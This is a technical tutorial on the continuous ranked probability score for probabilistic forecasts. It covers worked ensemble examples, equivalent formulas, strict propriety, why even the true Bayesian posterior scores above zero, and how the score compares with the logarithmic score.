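# The continuous ranked probability score, and why the true Bayesian posterior does not score zero

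## What the score measures and how to compute it

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how well a forecast, given as a probability distribution, matches the single value that then occurred. Lower scores are better, and no score falls below zero. The CRPS is a scoring rule, meaning a function that takes a forecast distribution and an outcome and returns a number. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call it the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for real-valued variables. Hydrologists, economists and machine-learning practitioners use it too.

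The CRPS is strictly proper, which means that the true distribution scores better on average than any other forecast. Because of how the CRPS is defined, however, even the true distribution scores above zero unless the outcome is certain, whereas a perfect prediction scores zero under most measures of error.

### Forecasts that are distributions

A predictive distribution is a forecast that assigns probabilities to all the possible values of a quantity, such as tomorrow's wind speed at noon. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), $F(x)$, is the probability that the quantity is at most $x$. It rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases, and rises fastest where the forecaster has put the most probability.

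$F$ often can't be written as a formula. A weather centre, for example, runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and gets a list of wind speeds. A finite set of values that represents a distribution is called an ensemble, and each value is a member. *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* (Zamo and Naveau, 2017) takes these terms from meteorology. The CDF of an ensemble with $M$ members is a step function that rises by $1/M$ at each member.

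State estimation, or data assimilation, tracks something that changes, such as the atmosphere, by combining a model with a stream of imperfect observations. It has two predictive distributions, and the CRPS can score either. The forecast distribution (the prior) describes the state before the newest observation arrives. The analysis distribution (the posterior) describes the state after Bayes' theorem, or an approximation to it, has incorporated that observation. Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) treat the subject from this Bayesian standpoint in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, and write an ensemble as an average of point masses, one for each member.

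### The definition, worked by hand

Write $y$ for the value that occurred. The CRPS sets the forecast CDF beside a step that stands at 0 to the left of $y$ and at 1 from $y$ onwards. It squares the gap between the two at every $x$ and integrates:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ equals 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. This step function is the CDF that a forecaster certain of $y$ would issue.

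Take a wind forecast with five members, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16 metres per second, and suppose that the true wind was 11. The staircase rises by 0.2 at each member. Between neighbouring breakpoints both curves are flat, so the integral is a sum of rectangles (computed):

| Stretch of $x$ | $F(x)$ | Step at 11 | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
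| 9 to 10 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 to 11 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 11 to 12 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 12 to 16 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |

The total is 0.88 metres per second. Both curves are at 0 below 8 and at 1 above 16, so those regions add nothing. The mean of the five members is exactly 11, so anyone who checked only the ensemble mean would have found no error.

The score integrates the squared difference between the two curves. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025), a memorandum from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes it as the area between the curves, which is a useful picture but leaves out the square. Without the square, the five rectangles add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 2.40, which is the average distance of the members from 11. Zamo and Naveau prove that the unsquared integral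 always equals this average, and that a forecaster minimises it in the long run by putting every member at the median, which removes the spread an ensemble is meant to provide.

### Three readings of one number

*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) gives three equivalent expressions for the CRPS in a single equation. Each can be used to answer a slightly different question about the forecast.

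For any threshold $x$, the forecast gives probability $F(x)$ that the wind will be at most $x$. The Brier score, the standard score for yes-or-no forecasts, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the wind was at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is the integrand above, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. In the example, the ensemble gives probability 0.6 to a wind of at most 10.5. The wind was 11, so the outcome is 0 and the Brier score at that threshold is $0.6^2 = 0.36$.

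The score is sensitive to distance because it uses the probability that the outcome is at most $x$. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, gives an example with three ordered categories in which the third occurs. One forecaster put all the probability on the first category and another put it all on the second. The ordinary Brier score rates them equally, although the second forecaster was closer. Applying the Brier score to cumulative probabilities gives the first forecaster 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 1 = 1. This cumulative version is the ranked probability score, and the CRPS extends it to a continuum of categories.

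**Quantiles.** The quantile at level $\alpha$, written $Q(\alpha)$, is the value that the quantity stays at or below with probability $\alpha$. The pinball loss grades one such statement. If the outcome lands above the quantile the loss is $\alpha$ times the distance, and if it lands below the loss is $1-\alpha$ times the distance. At level 0.9, then, a quantile that is too low costs nine times as much per unit as one that is too high. The CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels:

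$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\alpha\bigl(y-Q(\alpha)\bigr)\,d\alpha,\qquad \rho_\alpha(u)=u\,(\alpha-\mathbf{1}\{u<0\})$$

The factor of 2 is easy to lose when copying the formula. It comes from the way the first two readings fit together, which *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) explains with one double integral. Choose a threshold $x$ and a level $\alpha$. Charge the forecaster $1-\alpha$ if the outcome is at or below $x$ while the $\alpha$-quantile is above it, charge $\alpha$ if the outcome is above $x$ while the quantile is at or below it, and otherwise charge nothing. Adding up these charges over $x$ for a fixed $\alpha$ gives the pinball loss. Now fix $x$ and add them up over $\alpha$. If the outcome is above $x$, the forecaster pays $\alpha$ for every level up to $F(x)$, and

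$$\int_0^{F(x)}\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac12F(x)^2,$$

which is half the Brier score at $x$. The other case gives $\tfrac12(1-F(x))^2$ in the same way. So the total charge is half the CRPS whichever sum comes first.

The quantile form suits forecasts given as quantiles. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a general-purpose prediction model for tabular data, computes the integral exactly, one segment of the quantile curve at a time.

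**Pairs.** The last form needs no integral at all:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the true value. The second is half the average distance between two draws. The distribution must have a finite mean, because otherwise both averages are infinite.

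For the five members, the distances to 11 are 3, 2, 1, 1 and 5, with mean 12/5 = 2.40. The distances between the ten distinct pairs of members are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 3, 7, 2, 6 and 4, which sum to 38. Each pair counts twice among the 25 ordered pairs, and a member paired with itself adds zero, so the average is 76/25 = 3.04 and half of it is 1.52. The score is 2.40 − 1.52 = 0.88, as before.

Why do the integral and the pair formula agree? The distance between two numbers $a$ and $b$ is the length of the stretch between them, and on that stretch exactly one of the steps at $a$ and $b$ has already risen. Hence

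$$|a-b|=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{x\ge a\}-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge b\}\bigr)^2dx$$

Write $H(x)$ for the step at $y$. A step equals its own square, and the average of $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge X\}$ over draws of $X$ is $F(x)$. Putting $a=X$ and $b=y$ and averaging therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|=\int(F-2FH+H)\,dx$$

With $a=X$ and $b=X'$, independence turns the average of the product into $F^2$, and

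$$\mathbb{E}|X-X'|=\int(2F-2F^2)\,dx$$

Subtracting half of the second from the first leaves $\int(F^2-2FH+H)\,dx$. Because $H=H^2$, that is $\int(F-H)^2\,dx$, the definition.

Because the pair formula subtracts spread, Ruparell and colleagues ask whether a forecaster could earn a low score by making the ensemble enormously wide. The integral form shows that the score cannot go negative, and in the example, widening the ensemble raises the score. Doubling every member's distance from the true value of 11 gives an ensemble of 5, 7, 9, 13 and 21. The subtracted term doubles to 3.04, but the average distance to the truth also doubles, to 4.80, so the score rises to 1.76.

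For large ensembles the pair formula is slow, since a thousand members make a million ordered pairs. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, the guide to a package for the statistical language R, sort the members first and use

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(x_{(i)}-y\bigr)\bigl(M\,\mathbf{1}\{y<x_{(i)}\}-i+\tfrac12\bigr)$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest member. In the example the five terms come to 0.12, 0.24, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.20, which add up to 0.88 once more. They are also the five pieces of the pinball integral, because in a five-member ensemble the smallest member is the quantile for all levels up to 0.2, the next one for levels from 0.2 to 0.4, and so on.

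Each of these formulas gives the CRPS of the ensemble itself. If the members are a sample from some underlying distribution, the result is higher on average than that distribution's score. The fair CRPS corrects for the number of members.

### Single-valued forecasts and units

If a forecaster gives a single number $a$ with no uncertainty, the forecast CDF is a step at $a$. The squared gap is then 1 between $a$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so the score is $|a-y|$. The pair formula gives the same result more quickly because its second term is zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the CRPS has the same unit as the quantity itself and allows probabilistic forecasts to be compared directly with single-valued ones. For example, a mean CRPS in metres per second can be compared with a mean absolute error in metres per second.

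The comparison is fair only over many occasions. On the day in the example, a forecast of the ensemble median, 10, would have scored 1, slightly worse than the ensemble's 0.88, while a forecast of the ensemble mean would have scored 0. A single number can match the outcome exactly by luck and score 0, which a distribution with any width cannot do.

If the forecast stays fixed and $y$ moves, the score changes at the rate $2F(y)-1$, which is negative to the left of the median and positive to the right of it. So a forecast gets its lowest, and therefore best, score when the outcome falls on its median. The median of the five members is 10, and a wind speed of 10 gives a score of 2.20 − 1.52 = 0.68. Jordan and colleagues plot the same effect for a skewed forecast, a gamma distribution, alongside the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. The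 logarithmic score is lowest when the outcome falls at the peak of the density.

### The formula for a normal distribution

Many forecasts take the form of a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Measure the outcome in standard deviations from the mean, $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, and let $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ be the density and the CDF of the standard normal distribution. Then

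$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

This follows from the pair formula. The average distance from a normal draw to $y$ is $\sigma[z(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)]$. The difference between two independent draws is also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so its average absolute value is $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Half of that, $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, is the last term.

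The table sets the result beside the score of a forecaster who names $\mu$ alone (computed):

| Outcome's distance from $\mu$ | Score for naming $\mu$ alone | Score for the normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.234 $\sigma$ |
| 1 $\sigma$ | 1 $\sigma$ | 0.602 $\sigma$ |
| 2 $\sigma$ | 2 $\sigma$ | 1.453 $\sigma$ |

In the first row, the outcome falls exactly at the centre of the forecast, and the score is still 0.234 standard deviations, or 0.47 metres per second when $\sigma$ = 2 metres per second. This is the lowest score the forecast can get. The normal forecast's score is lower than the absolute error once the outcome is more than about 0.26 standard deviations from the centre, and far from the centre it is close to the absolute error minus $0.564\,\sigma$. Anyone writing code for the formula can test it against a value in Zamo and Naveau, who give 0.2365178 for a standard normal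 forecast and an outcome of −0.0841427.

When the forecast centre is one unit from the truth, the score depends only on the stated standard deviation $\sigma$. The score is 1 at $\sigma=0$, falls to 0.726 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.602 at $\sigma=1$, then rises to 0.663 at $\sigma=2$ and 1.034 at $\sigma=4$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $z^2=\ln 2$, so the best choice is $\sigma\approx1.20$, with a score of 0.595. Both too much and too little confidence worsen the score, and a forecaster off by one unit does about as badly with a standard deviation of 4 as with no uncertainty at all.

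### When the score is exactly zero

The score is zero if and only if the forecaster put all the probability on the value that occurs. If they did, the forecast CDF is the same as the step, so there is no gap to integrate.

For the other direction, suppose that the forecaster has put some probability $p>0$ on values at least a distance $d>0$ below $y$. Then $F(x)\ge p$ everywhere between $y-d$ and $y$. The step is still at 0 there, so the squared gap is at least $p^2$ over a stretch of length $d$, and

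$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)\ge d\,p^2>0$$

The same bound holds for probability above $y$. If the forecaster puts probability $p$ on values more than $d$ above $y$, then $F(x)\le 1-p$ between $y$ and $y+d$, where the step function is already 1. Any probability not on $y$ lies some positive distance from it, so a forecast can score zero only if it puts all its probability on $y$.

This argument holds whether or not the probabilities were correct. A Bayesian posterior that leaves any doubt about the state has some width, so it scores above zero on every occasion, however well it describes what the observer could know. A forecaster could score zero every time only by knowing the outcome in advance.

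Skill scores express a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that the "optimal" forecast used to define that largest improvement is typically a point mass on the value that occurred. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* objects to this standard because forecasters cannot control uncertainty about the initial conditions, which often makes a "perfect" score unattainable.

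### Origins, and a warning about signs

The score came out of research on how to get people to state their probabilities honestly. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, objected that existing rules for continuous quantities used only the density at the exact value that occurred and ignored probability close by. In their alternative, an experimenter picks a threshold, asks for the probability that the quantity is at most that threshold, and pays the subject by a quadratic rule. A subject who does not know the threshold does best to state the whole CDF honestly. The payment still depends on an arbitrary threshold, so the experimenter integrates over all of them. With equal weight on every threshold, the result is the CRPS. The method reached a wider audience through Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*,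 which most later authors cite for the definition.

According to a footnote in the 1973 report, Brown had found an apparently equivalent rule in a different way, and *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) credits the definition to Brown. The report also builds a second family of rules from stated quantiles, starting from the problem of a newsboy who must decide how many papers to order. The two families overlap, although they differ in general and the report calls them "completely different". With linear losses and equal weight on all quantile levels, the quantile construction gives the CRPS, up to a constant factor and a term that does not depend on the forecast. Allen and colleagues credit this quantile form to *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables* (Laio and Tamea, 2007).

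Atmospheric scientists began using the score seriously after 2000, when Hersbach published a way to decompose it for ensemble prediction systems. Its use had long been limited because there were no closed formulas and users had to integrate numerically. Gneiting and Raftery took the pair formula from work by Baringhaus and Franz, used it to derive the formula for normal distributions, and stated that the score is strictly proper among distributions with a finite mean. They published their report as a journal article in 2007, and much of the later literature builds on it.

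That article also reverses the sign. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward to be maximised, so they put a minus sign in front of the integral. Matheson and Winkler had also written their score as a payoff. Waghmare and Ziegel report that both conventions are still used, but that most recent work treats the score as a penalty, with lower values better. Under the reward convention, the five-member forecast would score −0.88. A table of negative CRPS values almost certainly follows that convention, and its best forecast is the one with the score closest to zero.

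## A forecaster who knows the true distribution

Suppose that each day's wind speed is a draw from a distribution $G$, and that a forecaster knows $G$ and states it. Only someone who knew more about that particular day could do better. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no other forecast scores lower than this one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\qquad\text{for all } F \text{ and } G$$

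A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecast can match the true distribution's expected score only when the two are the same, $F=G$. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the squared error of a forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right mean has the same expected score as the true distribution, however wide or narrow the forecast is. The CRPS can be proved strictly proper in a few lines of algebra.

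### Splitting the expected score

Fix a threshold $x$. With probability $G(x)$ the outcome is at most $x$, the step in the definition stands at 1, and the squared gap is $(1-F(x))^2$. With probability $1-G(x)$ the step is still at 0 and the squared gap is $F(x)^2$. The average squared gap at $x$ is therefore

$$G(1-F)^2+(1-G)F^2=F^2-2FG+G=(F-G)^2+G(1-G)$$

Integrating over all thresholds gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)=\int (F-G)^2\,dx+\int G(1-G)\,dx$$

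The integral of $(F-G)^2$ is the divergence, the increase in expected score from forecasting $F$ when $G$ is true. The integral of $G(1-G)$ is the entropy of the score, which the forecaster can't change because it does not contain $F$.

The divergence is zero when $F=G$. If $F$ and $G$ differ at some $x$, they also differ by at least some fixed amount on a short interval to the right of $x$, because CDFs are continuous from the right. The integral of the squared difference over that interval is positive, so the divergence is positive, which proves that the CRPS is strictly proper. The proof needs a finite mean because otherwise the entropy is infinite and every forecast has an infinite expected score.

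Suppose the wind is either 8 or 12 metres per second, each with probability one half. Between 8 and 12 the true CDF is 0.5, so the entropy is 4 × 0.25 = 1.00. A forecaster who forecasts this distribution scores 1.00 whichever value occurs. A forecaster who gives probability 0.8 to 8 and 0.2 to 12 scores 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 on days when the wind is 8 and 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 on days when it is 12, which averages 1.36. The extra 0.36 is the divergence, 4 × (0.8 − 0.5)².

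Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, writes this decomposition with a minus sign before the entropy. The sign should be a plus, because a minus would give the true forecast a negative expected score, and the score is an integral of squares, which cannot be negative.

### The lowest average score

The expected CRPS of the true distribution is the minimum expected score. The pair formula in the previous section rested on the identity $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|=\int(2F-2F^2)\,dx$, and applying it to $G$ gives

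$$\int G(1-G)\,dx=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $G$. The minimum expected score is half the average difference between two such draws. It is zero only if $G$ is 0 or 1 at every threshold, in other words only if the outcome is certain.

Economists know this quantity as the Gini deviation. Dividing it by the mean gives the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, note that it is zero only for a constant and does not change when every value shifts by the same amount. So a forecaster who knows the climate of a windy place and one who knows the climate of a calm place will have different minimum scores only if the winds in the two places vary by different amounts.

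For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the minimum expected score is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi\approx0.564\,\sigma$, the magnitude of the last term in the normal formula. A forecaster who gives only the median gets the absolute error as a score, which averages $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798\,\sigma$. Giving the whole distribution lowers the average score by 29 percent, and no forecaster with the same information can lower it further.

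For other distributions the saving can be larger or smaller, but it always lies within fixed limits. Let $m$ be the median. The mean absolute error of a forecaster who always names $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}|Y-m|=\int_{-\infty}^{m}G\,dx+\int_{m}^{\infty}(1-G)\,dx=\int\min(G,\,1-G)\,dx$$

The last step holds because $G$ is at most one half to the left of the median and at least one half from the median onwards. Now write the integrand of the entropy as a product:

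$$G(1-G)=\min(G,\,1-G)\times\max(G,\,1-G)$$

The larger of two numbers that add up to 1 lies between one half and 1. So at every threshold the entropy's integrand is between half of the median's integrand and the whole of it, and integration keeps the inequality:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-m|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}|Y-m|$$

Han and colleagues prove a general bound on ratios of this kind, and it shows that neither limit can be tightened. A two-valued outcome with equal probabilities reaches the lower limit, as in the example above, where the median forecaster averages an error of 2 and the truth averages 1. An outcome that is almost always the same comes close to the upper limit. The table gives both averages in units of the outcome's standard deviation (computed):

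| True distribution | Mean absolute error of the median | Minimum expected score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, equally likely | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.577 | 0.67 |
| Normal | 0.798 | 0.564 | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.72 |
| Laplace (double exponential) | 0.707 | 0.530 | 0.75 |
| Rare event, probability 1 percent | 0.101 | 0.099 | 0.99 |

The uniform distribution has the highest possible value in the third column. Glasser proved in 1962 that the Gini deviation is never more than $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$ times the standard deviation. The normal distribution's value is within 3 percent of this maximum.

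The minimum expected CRPS depends on how variable the outcome is, so a low average CRPS is not by itself evidence of a good forecaster. Suppose the wind speed at a calm site is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and the forecaster there gives a normal distribution with the right mean but a standard deviation of 2. The expected score is 0.656 metres per second. At a gusty site where the standard deviation is 2, a forecaster who gives the true distribution has an expected score of 1.128. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, because otherwise differences in difficulty get mixed up with differences in skill.

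### One day against many days

The proof concerns average scores, and on a single day another forecast often scores better than the true distribution. Let the true distribution $G$ be standard normal and let the outcome be 0. A forecaster who named 0 scores 0, and one who stated $G$ scores 0.234. Over many days, the forecaster who always names 0 averages 0.798, and the one who always states $G$ averages 0.564, which is better by 0.234.

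The number 0.234 appears twice because the score of $G$ at its own median equals the average margin by which $G$ beats the median forecast. By the pair formula, both equal $\mathbb{E}|Y-m|-\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$ for every distribution. The median forecaster's margin on a lucky day shrinks as the outcome moves away from the median, so the most they can win by on one day equals the amount they lose by on average.

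In the normal case, the median forecaster scores better on 21 percent of days. On the other days the full distribution scores better, by up to 0.564. Someone who compared the two forecasters on a single day would therefore pick the worse one about a fifth of the time.

Even a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets scores that vary a lot from day to day. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) reports a simulation that scored a standard normal forecast on 100,000 draws from the same distribution. The scores had a skewness of 1.9, where a symmetric distribution has 0. Most days score a little above the minimum of 0.234, and a few surprising days score much higher. The normal formula gives a median score of 0.409, well under the mean of 0.564, and only about 35 percent of days score above the mean (computed). A short run of forecasts can easily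 miss the surprising days and make any forecaster look better than they are.

### Two attempts to give the truth a zero

Subtracting the entropy of $G$ from the score leaves, on average, the divergence, which is zero for the true distribution and positive for any other forecast. This adjustment requires knowing $G$. An experimenter who generated the outcomes on a computer knows it and can report the divergence, but a forecaster of real wind can't, because the true distribution is unknown.

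One might then subtract the entropy of the *stated* distribution, which is always available. For a forecast $F$ that entropy is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, so the adjusted score is

$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

This is the pair formula without the factor ½, an easy mistake to make in code. When the forecaster reports the true distribution, $X$, $X'$ and the outcome are all draws from $G$, so the two averages are equal and the expected score is exactly zero.

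The adjusted score also fails as a score because it rewards forecasters for overstating their uncertainty. If the true distribution is standard normal and a forecaster states a normal distribution centred at 0, the expected adjusted score is 0.328 for a stated standard deviation of 0.5, zero for 1, −0.473 for 2 and −3.265 for 10 (computed). Lower is better, so the forecaster can improve the score without limit by stating a wider distribution. The correct formula gives 0.610, 0.564, 0.656 and 2.377 for the same four forecasts, with the lowest value at the true standard deviation of 1.

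The five-member ensemble from the previous section shows the same failure. Without the ½, it scores 2.40 − 3.04 = −0.64. Doubling every member's distance from the truth raised the correct score, but it lowers the faulty one to −1.28. A negative value in a table of CRPS results can therefore come from this mistake as well as from the reward convention.

The coefficient has to be exactly ½. For normal forecasts of a standard normal outcome, replacing it by $c$ makes the best stated standard deviation $\sqrt{2c^2/(1-2c^2)}$, which equals the true value of 1 only at $c=\tfrac12$. The best standard deviation to state is 0.69 at $c=0.4$ and 1.60 at $c=0.6$. When $c$ is about 0.71 or more, there is no best standard deviation, because a wider forecast always scores better.

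Errors of this kind can also reward forecasts that are too narrow. The quadratic score for densities is $-2f(y)+\int f^2$, where $f$ is the forecast density. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, note that it becomes improper without the integral. The remaining term rewards only a high density at the outcome, so forecasters gain by concentrating probability near the likeliest value. Gneiting and Raftery show that if the truth is standard normal, a uniform distribution on a narrow enough interval around 0 beats it. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, the uniform forecast has an average density at the outcome of 0.383, against 0.282 for the truth (computed). They also criticise a model-selection criterion that adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean, with lower values being better.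 The true distribution averages twice its variance on this criterion, while a point forecast at the true mean averages only once that variance.

Could some cleverer adjustment work? Waghmare and Ziegel show that the entropy of a strictly proper score must be strictly concave, and this rules it out. Take two different distributions $P$ and $Q$, and let a fair coin decide which one produces the outcome. For a forecaster who does not see the coin, the truth is the half-and-half mixture $M$. Writing $H$ for the expected score of the truth and $S(M,P)$ for the expected score of $M$ when $P$ is true,

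$$H(M)=\tfrac12S(M,P)+\tfrac12S(M,Q)>\tfrac12H(P)+\tfrac12H(Q)$$

The inequality follows from applying strict propriety twice. If every true distribution had an average score of zero, the inequality would become $0>0$, so no strictly proper score can give the truth an average of zero in all cases. The inequality also means that a forecaster who sees the coin expects a lower score than one who doesn't. A score that gave both of them zero would not reflect the value of the extra information.

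### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, $-\log f(y)$, which is also strictly proper. Its expected value splits in the same way, into the Shannon entropy, $-\int g\log g\,dx$, where $g$ is the true density, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\int g\log(g/f)\,dx$.

The Shannon entropy of a discrete quantity is never negative and is zero only when one outcome is certain. For a continuous quantity, zero has no special meaning. If the true distribution is normal, the minimum expected logarithmic score is $1.419+\log\sigma$, which is zero at $\sigma\approx0.242$ and negative for smaller $\sigma$. The sign depends on the units. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, the true forecast has an expected logarithmic score of −0.19. In kilometres per hour, the standard deviation is 0.72 and the expected score is 1.09. The minimum expected CRPS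 is 0.113 metres per second or 0.406 kilometres per hour, which are the same speed.

So a forecaster can't judge a forecast by the raw value of either score. But the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores can be interpreted on its own. Du explains that with base-2 logarithms, a difference of one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcome, on average, twice the probability that the other did.

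### Ranking forecasts that are all wrong

The two scores agree that the truth is best. They can disagree about everything else. Let the truth be standard normal again (computed, with natural logarithms):

| Stated forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 (the truth) | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.226 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 0.656 | 1.737 |
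| The single value 0 | 0.798 | infinite |

The CRPS ranks an overconfident forecaster who states half the true standard deviation above a cautious one who states twice the true value. The logarithmic score reverses the order. Du finds that, for the same kind of pair, the quadratic score also ranks the wider forecast higher, while the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, rates the two equally.

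The CRPS penalizes a forecaster more for multiplying the true scale by a factor greater than 1 than for dividing by it. Take normal forecasts with the correct mean. The divergence $\int(F-G)^2$ is symmetric, so stating a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 raises the expected score above its minimum by as much as stating 1 when the truth is 2. Measuring the second case in units twice as large turns it into a forecast of 0.5 when the truth is 1, and halves the excess. The excess is therefore exactly twice as large for the wide forecast (0.092) as for the narrow one (0.046). Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the wide forecast has the larger excess for any distribution and any such factor. For the logarithmic score, the direction depends on the family of distributions. Overstating the scale is penalized less than understating it in the normal, exponential and Laplace cases, and more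 in the inverse gamma case.

The effect is large enough to change real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading teams from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions of deaths in each US state. The four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher on average under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, and none ranked lower. The CRPS favoured the four with the narrowest forecasts, raising them by 1.75 places on average and lowering none. They found the same tendency among retail sales forecasts from the M5 forecasting competition. For each of 30 climate models, they also took the locations where the model's temperature distribution was too wide and made it too narrow by the same factor, which lowered the CRPS divergence for all 30.

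Waghmare and Ziegel think it is unsurprising and unavoidable that scores disagree in this way. Any score must weight different kinds of error, and two scores with different weights will sometimes rank two flawed forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Someone who uses CRPS to choose between imperfect models should therefore check separately whether the chosen model is overconfident.

Buchweitz and colleagues also conclude that a proper score gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe, but that this belief has to include their doubts about their own model. Suppose that a forecaster's data show a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation on the day of the forecast will be either 2 or 0.5 with equal probability. Stating a standard normal distribution gives an expected CRPS of 0.774. Widening it to a standard deviation of about 1.15 gives 0.772, so the forecaster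 gains slightly by departing from the distribution in the data. Stating the mixture of the two possible normal distributions gives 0.764, the minimum (computed). The CRPS is still proper, since the mixture is the true distribution given what the forecaster knows.

### The objection that the CRPS is not local

A score is local if it depends only on the probability density that the forecaster gave to the value that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery report that the statistician Bernardo argued for locality in 1979, on the grounds that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability attached to a small interval around the true value. Bernardo also proved that, under regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper local score. The CRPS is not local, because it depends on the whole distribution, including the probabilities of values that did not occur.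 *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues on similar grounds against the ranked probability score, the CRPS's counterpart for ordered categories.

Du shows what can go wrong when the CRPS is used to score two-humped forecasts, and this example is a simplified version. Forecaster A spreads probability evenly over two intervals, from −1.5 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.5. Forecaster B uses the same shape moved one unit to the right, so B's intervals run from −0.5 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.5. The outcome is 0. A gave no probability to values within 0.5 of the outcome, while B gave them probability one half. The average distance to the outcome is 1 for A and 1.125 for B, and the subtracted spread term is 0.583 for both. A therefore gets the better CRPS, 0.417 against 0.542 for B (computed). The logarithmic score favors B, at 0.693 against infinity for A.

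A single day is weak evidence, because B would score better on average if B's distribution were true. Du gives a version of the example that holds on average. Suppose the outcome is always at or very near 0, and a modeller can choose only the centre of a two-humped distribution. Minimising the average CRPS puts the centre at 0, between the humps, so the model gives almost no probability to values near 0, where every outcome falls.

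The CRPS falls when a forecaster moves probability closer to the outcome without crossing it, because the forecast CDF gets closer to the step. Writers who defend the CRPS usually say that it gives credit for probability near the outcome, but Du's example shows that this is too loose. Compared with A's forecast, B's has half of the probability nearer the outcome and half farther away, and whether that is an improvement depends on the user. Someone whose losses grow in proportion to the error would have preferred A's forecast. A gambler who spread all their money across the possible values in proportion to A's probabilities would have lost everything, and the logarithmic score measures how fast such a gambler's wealth grows.

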